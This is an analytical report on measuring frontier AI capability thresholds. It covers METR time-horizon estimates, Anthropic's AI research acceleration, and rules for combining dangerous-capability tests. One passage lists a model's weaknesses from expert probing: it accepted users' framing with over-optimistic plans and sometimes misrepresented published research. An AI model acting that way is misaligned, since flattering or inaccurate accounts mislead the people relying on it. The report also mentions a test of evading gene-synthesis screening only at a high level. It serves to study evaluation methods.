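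Errors in the horizon itself multiply, so it makes sense to divide up the variance of its logarithm. If all 16 results count equally, the task set accounts for roughly half the variance, the noise correction for a third and the curve for only 3%. Interactions make up the remaining tenth, mostly because the noise correction barely affects the shared-slope estimate. Multiplying the separate effects of the shared slope and the noise correction predicts 5.3 hours, but applying both together gives 7.9 hours.

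Two of the 16 results, 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, fall just below the lower limit of the bootstrap interval. Reasonable choices can therefore move an estimate outside the interval when combined, even if each one alone does not.

The grid is a small global analysis, but it leaves out most of the factors that could matter. METR applied it to one model and did not combine its choices with different scaffolds, token budgets or ways of scoring cheating. As the previous two sections show, the token budget and the treatment of cheating can each change a horizon by more than any choice in the grid.

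Different conventions for human times are also missing. METR's noise correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, while counting people's failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. If the two effects multiplied, the combined estimate would be between 23% lower and 10% higher than the standard one. They may well not, since both depend on the same uncertain human times. The untested combinations can be tested using only stored results, except those that involve new scaffolds or larger token budgets.

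### Other statistical models

The standard curve treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time, ln t, with a spline, a flexible curve, constrained so that difficulty never falls as human time rises. One version also used item response theory to give each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of equal length could differ.

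Difficulty rose with human time in an approximately straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results for families of tasks they had held back, both of their versions beat the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures.

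That is compatible with *BRIDGE* (2026), which fitted a straight line to METR's tasks and explained 81% of the variance in difficulty, because a line can fit the whole range well and still be wrong in one part of it. The difference mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide, so the new method changes the estimates for earlier models more than any current determination. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those in the suite, and that a straight-line model wouldn't detect it.

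They also found that repeated attempts at a task provide less information than independent attempts would. If attempts were independent given a task's length, about 60% of sets of attempts at one task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. Running a model more times on the same tasks therefore can't narrow the error bar much.

The 80% horizon is less settled than the 50% one. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length from the average success rate across all tasks of that length. Hard tasks lower the second figure. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gives an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second. METR's published figure was around 15 minutes.

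A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model, also using the second definition, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The results probably differ because Moss's model treats estimated and measured human times alike, so errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length. Anyone who sets a threshold using an 80% horizon needs to state which definition they mean and how they deal with estimated times.

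### Why trends are more robust than levels

To estimate the pace of progress, METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon against each leading model's release date. The slope of that line gives the doubling time. If an error multiplies every horizon by the same factor, the line moves up or down but keeps its slope.

Suppose the best horizon rises from 15 minutes to 16 hours in two years. This is a 64-fold increase, or six doublings, so the doubling time is four months. If the human time recorded for every task is twice as long as it should be, the true horizons are 7.5 minutes and 8 hours, and the doubling time is still four months. But if only the times for long tasks are twice as long as they should be, the true rise is from 15 minutes to 8 hours, which is five doublings, or one every 4.8 months.

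In November 2026, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in how long humans take on tasks throughout the calculation of AI time horizons. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less robust. If METR's contractors were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

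The public data don't show whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR reports.

Changing the tasks affects the trend more than recalculating the human times does. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to different testing software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports revised estimates that range from 57% lower for one version of GPT-4 to 55% higher for GPT-5. Estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the revisions to the new tasks and to chance.

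Switching software also had some effect. On the old tasks, it lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9 minutes to 6 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164, although chance variation accounts for part of both changes. The trend for the longest tasks also depends heavily on guesswork, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

Even a reliable record of past growth doesn't determine the forecast. Moss fitted four shapes of growth to METR's data, and all four fitted about equally well. Steady exponential growth would lead to a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and accelerating growth would lead to one in November 2027. A curve that levels off would almost never reach it.

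### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models failed too few of its tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a replacement suite with much longer tasks, along with new robustness checks and diagnostics, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

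That is more than three times the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 in March, though the two figures come from different task suites. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the measurements now cover longer tasks but depend more on the assumption that was already weakest for long tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues also added a few tasks in which success is a matter of judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers assessed the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a reliable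 trend.

The gap between test tasks and real work may be larger than all the statistical uncertainty. Faisal cites a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after an adjustment. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Companies' own tasks need background knowledge and often have no clear test of success, so the two horizons measure different things. A threshold for automating a research department concerns work like the companies' own tasks, while a threshold for writing a working exploit is closer to METR's tasks.

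### Stating a threshold in hours

A threshold worded as "a time horizon of 8 hours" is incomplete because it doesn't state the success rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% divides Opus 4.6's horizon by ten, a larger change than any in METR's March analysis. The threshold also needs to specify the task suite, the statistical method, the scaffold and the token budget. Otherwise a correction like the one on 3 March could change whether a model meets the threshold without anyone running the model again.

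Using a fixed method makes the verdict reproducible but not necessarily right, so the threshold also needs a margin. With a threshold of 8 hours, the verdict on Opus 4.6 should be "cannot rule out", because the 16 results and the bootstrap interval both include values above and below it. The bootstrap interval alone would rule out a crossing only if the threshold were above 66 hours, more than five times the estimate.

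Drafters could instead set the threshold as a multiple of an older model's horizon on the same tasks, such as four times that of Opus 4.5. An error that affects both models equally then cancels out. METR notes that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller error bars than single horizons, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. This doesn't correct errors that affect one model more than the other. For example, removing the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon far more than most other models' horizons.

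A threshold based on how fast task length grows avoids most errors in estimating the length itself, but it has other problems. If the limit were a doubling time of 150 days, it would not have been crossed on METR's old task suite, which gave 165 days, but would have been crossed on the new one, which gave 131. The error bars on both estimates include 150. It also takes several new models to detect a change of pace, and fast growth from a low level may not be dangerous yet.

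The trend is more useful for deciding when to test again. If T is the threshold, H the current horizon and D the doubling time, the time left before the model's successors cross is:

D × log₂(T/H)

With a threshold of 160 hours, a horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach the threshold in 7.2 months. Changing the doubling time by 10% moves the date by about three weeks. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the estimated horizon moves it much more, leaving 2.9 months if the true horizon is longer than estimated or 11.5 months if it is shorter. A developer that wants to test before the threshold could plausibly be crossed should therefore schedule the next assessment within three months.

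## Worked case: has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

A time horizon describes one model, but part of Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns how fast the company's whole development effort progresses. That part requires a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due largely to automation. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, in the July 2026 wording, the baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and faster growth in computing power or other inputs doesn't count towards the doubling.

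No test directly measures the pace of AI research, so analysts have to infer it from records of code, benchmark scores, experiments and staff surveys, each of which measures something slightly different.

### From lines of code to researcher uplift

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the average contributor produced 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the figure to estimate *researcher uplift*. An uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast, including thinking and going to meetings.

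Kwa starts from a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function:

Research output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

Here b is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code output grows by a factor of M and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of M^b. Kwa sets b at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked. With M = 8, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

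The formula makes an assumption about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as designing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the formula above. For other values, Kwa uses a pair of equations, in which U is the uplift and g is the increase in code written per hour of coding:

U = [b × g^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

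| Elasticity σ | Code per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (good substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because every row has to match the same eightfold rise in code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so each hour of coding must have become 23 times as productive. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough. The larger gain per hour applies to a smaller share of the work, so the overall uplift is about the same in both cases.

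This cancellation is partly luck. Kwa shows that it is almost exact when M is near e², or about 7.4. If the real multiple were 3.2 rather than 8, the same equations would give an uplift of 1.94 for σ = 0.5 and 1.65 for σ = 2. That range is still narrow, but the uplift would then depend on σ.

### How much of the new code counts?

AI may use more lines of code than a person would to do the same job. If it uses v times as many, the uplift is (M/v)^b. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines with AI as without (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls this estimate "sketchy", but using it for v would reduce the eightfold rise to a 4.4-fold one and the uplift to 2.1. If v were 2, the uplift would be exactly 2.

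Kwa doubts that verbosity is much higher than that. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of it, and rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. The newer models don't seem to write much wordier code than the old ones, so most of the later rise should be a real increase in output.

Some real code is worth little, though. If AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, or to between 1.84 and 2.08 with the central figure for verbosity. Researchers may also write things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a chart of every dependency in a project, or write code because it has become fun. On the other hand, the model assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work just 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.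 Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

Colleagues at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that code of very low value might account for about another factor of two. Adjusting for both leaves a rise of roughly 2.5 times, and Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6.

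### From faster researchers to faster research

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and faster coding doesn't provide it. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI risk at Redwood Research, has a simple model of the two inputs, which Kwa borrows:

Research pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 raises the pace by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77 times. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. If researchers spend half their time coding and the code is no more verbose than before, code output would have to rise about twelvefold to reach that uplift.

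Holding compute fixed isolates AI's contribution, but it can mean that a threshold is crossed only after research has already sped up considerably. Kwa imagines that research compute grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Research would then be about five times as fast, but AI alone would only just have doubled the pace.

### Varying the three assumptions together

Kwa fixes b at 0.5 for simplicity and says that a fuller analysis should vary it. Putting the steps together, with a for the labour exponent, gives:

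ln(research pace) = a × b × (ln 8 − ln v)

The ranges below are illustrative, and neither Kwa nor Greenblatt proposed them. The labour exponent a is uniform from 0.4 to 0.7, the coding share b is uniform from 0.3 to 0.7, and verbosity v is log-uniform from 1 to 2.5, meaning its logarithm is uniform. The three variables are independent.

The first-order indices can be calculated without simulation because the right-hand side is a product. Each factor alone contributes its own variance times the squared averages of the other two to the variance of the product. The three factors have averages of 0.55, 0.5 and 1.621 and variances of 0.0075, 0.0133 and 0.0700.

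- Labour exponent: 0.0075 × 0.5² × 1.621² = 0.0049
- Coding share: 0.0133 × 0.55² × 1.621² = 0.0106
- Verbosity: 0.0700 × 0.55² × 0.5² = 0.0053

The total variance is the average of the squared product minus the square of its average:

(0.55² + 0.0075) × (0.5² + 0.0133) × (1.621² + 0.0700) − (0.55 × 0.5 × 1.621)² = 0.0215

The middle column of the table shows each contribution divided by 0.0215. The last column shows the same analysis for the verdict on whether research pace has at least doubled.

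| Factor | First-order share, log of research pace | First-order share, verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Labour exponent | 23% | 8% |
| Coding share | 49% | 14% |
| Verbosity | 25% | 9% |
| Interactions | 3% | 69% |

Research runs at 1.15 to 2.77 times its old pace, and the pace more than doubles in about 7% of cases. Whether it doubles depends mostly on interactions between the three factors, because all three must be favourable. The pace never doubles when the labour exponent is below 0.48, the coding share is below 0.48 or the verbosity is above 1.94.

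Researcher uplift is above 2 in about 65% of cases, while the pace of research doubles in 7%. The choice between these two meanings of "twice as fast" affects the result far more than any parameter does. Setting the coding share to 0.7, the top of its range, raises the 7% to 31%. Setting the labour exponent or verbosity to its most favourable value raises it to 23% or 24%.

Anthropic's threshold requires another conversion because it concerns capabilities, which depend on training compute as well as on better methods. Cotra estimates that methods would have to advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, which assumes that methods used to supply between half and two-thirds of the progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, research at 1.77 times its old pace makes capabilities advance only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

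| Quantity | Estimate from Kwa's inputs | Cases above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8 times | – |
| Researcher uplift | 2.83 times | 65% |
| Research pace | 1.77 times | 7% |
| Growth in capabilities | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 0.2% at most |

The same eightfold rise in code can therefore support either a confident yes or a confident no. The last two rows probably lean too far towards no, because the analysis leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.55 times as productive, the pace of research would double in Kwa's central case.

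### Anthropic's changing estimates

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged its acceleration "well short" of a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and found it mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model didn't cross the AI research threshold and was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. That phrase concerns the other part of the threshold, the replacement of staff, and a company could double its pace long before it could do without its researchers.

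In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident in this view than before because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning they no longer registered improvements.

A private version, which METR read, came closer to the threshold. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic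 that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Later system cards contained higher figures than the spring's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from one for a Haiku model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November it had declared the threshold met, relying partly on what it expected from future models, which the words "observe or expect" allow. A sensitivity analysis of a verdict like this would have to vary the forecast as well as the measurements.

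### METR's independent assessment

METR published its own estimate on 5 November. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

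| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main calculation from Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range that wouldn't surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Different analyses give estimates that span a wider range than the statistical interval, and much of the extra width is at the low end. METR offers two explanations for why the estimate is lower when the analysis uses all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

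Under the rules in the earlier sections, the verdict on whether this evidence shows a doubling should be "cannot rule out", because a factor of 2 is well inside both the statistical interval and the range across analyses. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reads the evidence differently and thinks the threshold "has already been crossed".

Part of the difference comes from the baseline. Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate were 20% higher than that average, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to 1.6. If AI was already speeding up research by the end of that period, METR's baseline is too high and the true acceleration is larger.

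The other part is attribution. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, although it thinks that factors other than AI influenced the acceleration of late 2025. If 80% of an acceleration of 1.9 comes from AI, AI alone accounts for:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72 times

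If AI's contribution alone must double the rate of progress, the overall rate must reach 2.25 times its old level. The July wording seems to require only that the overall rate has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Suppose that AI doubles the effective labour and Anthropic doubles the research compute to match, both on top of their usual growth. In Greenblatt's model the pace doubles, but the labour alone would have raised it to only 2^0.55, or 1.46 times. AI then directly explains 46% of the acceleration. Someone could reply that Anthropic bought the extra compute because of AI, so the whole acceleration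 should be attributed to AI. Anthropic's wording excludes acceleration due to compute, which favours Tadepalli's way of counting, but it doesn't specifically address compute that a company adds because AI has made compute more useful.

Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic withheld much of the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to Cotra, they also cover the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have produced agreement.

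METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on attribution more than its published data can justify, though none of this gives a particular reason to think the estimate is too high or too low.

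### Experiments and self-reports

A randomised trial could measure AI's effect on researchers directly, but the obvious design no longer works. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower. When METR began a larger trial that August, many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this probably makes the estimated speed-up too low, since the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to stay away. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who had several AI agents running at once.

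METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

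That figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the total gain from AI. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed, and if the effects multiply, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they were without AI. Under Greenblatt's exponent, that would double the pace of research. If Opus 4.6 had given no benefit, the pace would be only 1.4 times what it was without AI. The pilot also covers only one task, with a result that is easy to measure.

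Self-reported speed-ups are larger and much less reliable. In METR's first trial, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down. Anthropic staff reported a median gain of 4 times in March 2026, and Cotra cites informal reports of about 12 times by November. With Greenblatt's exponent, a true researcher uplift of 4 would multiply the pace of research by 2.1, yet in April Anthropic thought it was well short of doubling its pace. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thinks an uplift of 4 is very unlikely.

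People may also be reporting how much time they save on tasks rather than how much more valuable their work is. A researcher who finishes a dashboard in an hour instead of a week has saved a lot of time, but may have gained little if nobody needed the dashboard. METR (2026) therefore asked about value separately from speed. The 349 technical workers it surveyed reported a median gain in value of between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR warns that even these figures may be too high. In a review that May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report.

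Cotra points out that the reports of 12 times are at least compatible with a doubling of overall progress. A doubling would require methods to advance 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times, and perhaps by 10 times as easy ideas run out. But this calculation assumes the doubling and works out the labour it would need, so it isn't independent evidence that the doubling happened.

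### The measurement that would narrow the estimate most

For Anthropic's threshold, measuring the pace itself more accurately would help most. If AI's share of the acceleration stays at 80%, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for the pace implies an AI-caused pace of 1.1 to 2.5 times. If the pace stays at 1.9 times and AI's share varies from 50% to 80%, the AI-caused pace ranges only from 1.45 to 1.72 times.

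To measure the pace, evaluators would run Anthropic's models since March 2024, including unreleased ones, on one new set of tasks. The set would need tasks hard enough that the newest models don't saturate it, and enough easy tasks to distinguish the oldest models from each other. Evaluators should fix the baseline period and the statistical method before they see the scores. They should also test other developers' models, because including them lowered METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. A longer run of the existing benchmarks would help less, since most of the disagreement comes from how analysts use the scores.

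Quarterly figures for research compute would help most to settle the attribution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, how much research AI performs, and how well people oversee that research. Testing Tadepalli's argument would require figures that separate compute for experiments from compute for large training runs. The amount of research AI performs has the same weakness as a measure that lines of code has, because AI could do 90% of the work by volume while the project's pace still depended on people.

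In Kwa's model, the coding share explains about half the variance in research pace, so it is the best input to measure for questions about pace. Anthropic could estimate it from calendars and work records from before 2025, without a new experiment. If the estimate were exactly 0.5, the proportion of cases with a doubled research pace would fall from 7% to under 1%, but a doubled researcher uplift would remain more likely than not.

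## Combining several tests into one verdict or risk score

Anthropic's AI research threshold is crossed if AI replaces the company's staff or if the pace of progress doubles. If the policy required both, an undisputed doubling would not be enough on its own.

Most determinations draw on several tests, so someone has to choose an *aggregation rule* for combining them. The rule is an input factor, like the grader or the pass mark, and an analyst can change it and recompute the verdict from stored results. Developers often don't state the rule, so outsiders have to infer it from the results and the verdict.

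### Any, all or an average

Under an "any" rule, one positive test is enough to cross the threshold, while an "all" rule requires every test to be positive. A weighted average lets strong results make up for weak ones. With overall expert judgement, experts consider all the evidence and decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

Suppose a developer runs five independent tests. Each wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time and correctly flags a dangerous one 90% of the time.

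| Rule | Harmless model flagged | Dangerous model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% | 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999% |
| At least three of the five | 0.1% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million | 0.9⁵ = 59% |

Flagging a model when three out of five tests are positive looks like the best rule only if all the tests measure the same ability. If each test covers a different route to an attack, a model that has mastered just one route is dangerous, but a majority vote would clear it. In that case, any positive test should flag the model, and the developer can reduce false alarms by making each test stricter. A false-alarm rate of 1% per test gives about 5% overall. If the tests cover steps that an attacker can't skip, the right rule is to flag a model only when all the tests are positive, though this misses 41% of dangerous models unless each test is very reliable.

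The table also assumes that the tests err independently. Tests that share a scaffold or a grader can all be wrong together. In the extreme case, five tests that always agree are equivalent to one test, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90% whichever rule the developer uses.

Averages raise the question of how far one ability can make up for another. Take a model that scores 90, 90 and 20 on three tests, with a threshold of 60:

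- arithmetic mean: (90 + 90 + 20) / 3 = 67, crossed
- geometric mean: (90 × 90 × 20)^(1/3) = 55, not crossed

With the arithmetic mean, the model would reach 60 even if it scored zero on the third test. With the geometric mean, it would need at least 27 on that test, and a zero on any test would make the whole score zero. The verdict also depends on the weights. If the first two tests share the remaining weight equally, the model reaches 60 as long as the third test's weight is below 43% with the arithmetic mean, or below 27% with the geometric mean. Equal weighting gives the third test 33%, which is between these limits, so the choice of mean changes the verdict.

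If an attacker could hire someone with the skill measured by the third test, the arithmetic mean is more accurate. If nobody else could supply that skill, even the geometric mean is too high, and the verdict should use the lowest score.

### Weaknesses that act as vetoes

Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1 but not CB-2 depends on two different rules. For CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports two automated tests built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model predicts how well RNA sequences perform an unknown function and designs better ones, and the benchmark is the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. In the other, the model predicts which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble, and the benchmark is ESM-2's performance. ESM-2 is a freely available AI model of proteins. Mythos 5.1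 beat both benchmarks.

If these tests had settled the matter, the model would have crossed under "any" and "all" alike. Anthropic considers them "necessary but not sufficient" and lists four weaknesses, found mainly through expert probing, that it regards as disqualifying:

- The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new.
- It accepted users' framing and gave over-optimistic plans until someone challenged it.
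- It sometimes misrepresented what published research had found.
- It gave unhedged estimates and laboratory plans that ignored stated limits.

The implied rule is that a model crosses the threshold only if it passes the tests and has none of these weaknesses. Under that rule, fixing just one weakness would not change the verdict. But all four findings could be wrong for the same reason, because the probing used an earlier version of the model without safety training, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. Better prompts and software also reduced the weaknesses somewhat, although gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. The lack of new ideas is therefore probably the most important finding. If a better scaffold had overcome it, Anthropic's case against a crossing would have been much weaker.

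A separate exercise was closer to the wording of CB-2, which concerns whether a model can replace scarce specialists. Five biologists, two specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered pathogen. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

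Giving this exercise more weight could have changed the verdict to "cannot rule out", but five teams are too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. The task was also to design protection for a crop, which may need different skills from designing a weapon.

Individual ratings from experts were less ambiguous. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemists considered the help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0. The median biology rating was 2. Nobody gave a 4, so the model falls short on this measure whether Anthropic uses the average, the median or the highest rating.

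For CB-1, by contrast, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having the capabilities even though it fell short on one test. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the mark of 0.80, and 0.58 on virology questions where experts average 0.22. A third test measured whether it could design DNA that gets past the screening of gene-synthesis companies. It met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, while the lower of two concern levels required all ten. A rule that required passing every test would have given "not CB-1", but Anthropic had already treated weaker models as having CB-1 capabilities and did the same here as a precaution. It reached the same pair of verdicts for Claude Opus 5 in July.

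No single result in the CB-1 tests could have reversed that verdict. If the 0.81 had been 0.79, the model would still have been generally more capable than its predecessors. When Anthropic is uncertain, it therefore applies the CB-1 label but not the CB-2 label. It did extend the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 beyond those it uses for weaker CB-1 models, so its response did not depend only on the CB-2 verdict.

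### Counting passes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes close to an explicit counting rule for biology. Astra beat the threshold on three of four tests for the High level, and OpenAI treated it as High. The tests cover laboratory troubleshooting, and most of the thresholds represent strong expert performance. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, because a model that refuses may still have the ability.

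| Test | Threshold | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI doesn't state how many tests a model must pass to count as High, so the next table applies several possible rules. The averaging rule divides each score by its threshold, then counts an average of 1 or more as High.

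| Rule | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Any test | High | High |
| At least three | Not High (two passes) | High (three passes) |
| All four | Not High | Not High |
| Average of score ÷ threshold | High (1.17) | High (1.44) |

If the rule is "at least three", the verdict depends on how OpenAI treats refusals in the tacit-knowledge test. That test has 60 questions, and the two scores imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. Excluding those 16 gives 38/44, or 86%, still above the threshold. The verdict changes only if they are counted as failures, which is the hardest treatment to defend in a test for dangerous capabilities.

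The Critical verdict in biology depends less on the choice of rule. Astra passed none of the four tests for that level, so "any", "all" and majority rules all give "not Critical". The pass marks are a bigger source of doubt, because OpenAI calls them preliminary. Astra scored 0.528 on predicting which virus shells assemble, against a pass mark of 0.600. Under an "any" rule, lowering that mark by 12% would have reversed the verdict.

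A pass mark like Anthropic's would be lower still. ESM-2 scores 0.288 on OpenAI's version of the test, so Astra would easily pass if it only had to beat ESM-2. The two versions use different data and scores, and OpenAI's gives the model thousands of labelled examples, but the comparison still shows that similar tests can count as evidence for a dangerous capability at one company and against it at another.

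### When judgement decides

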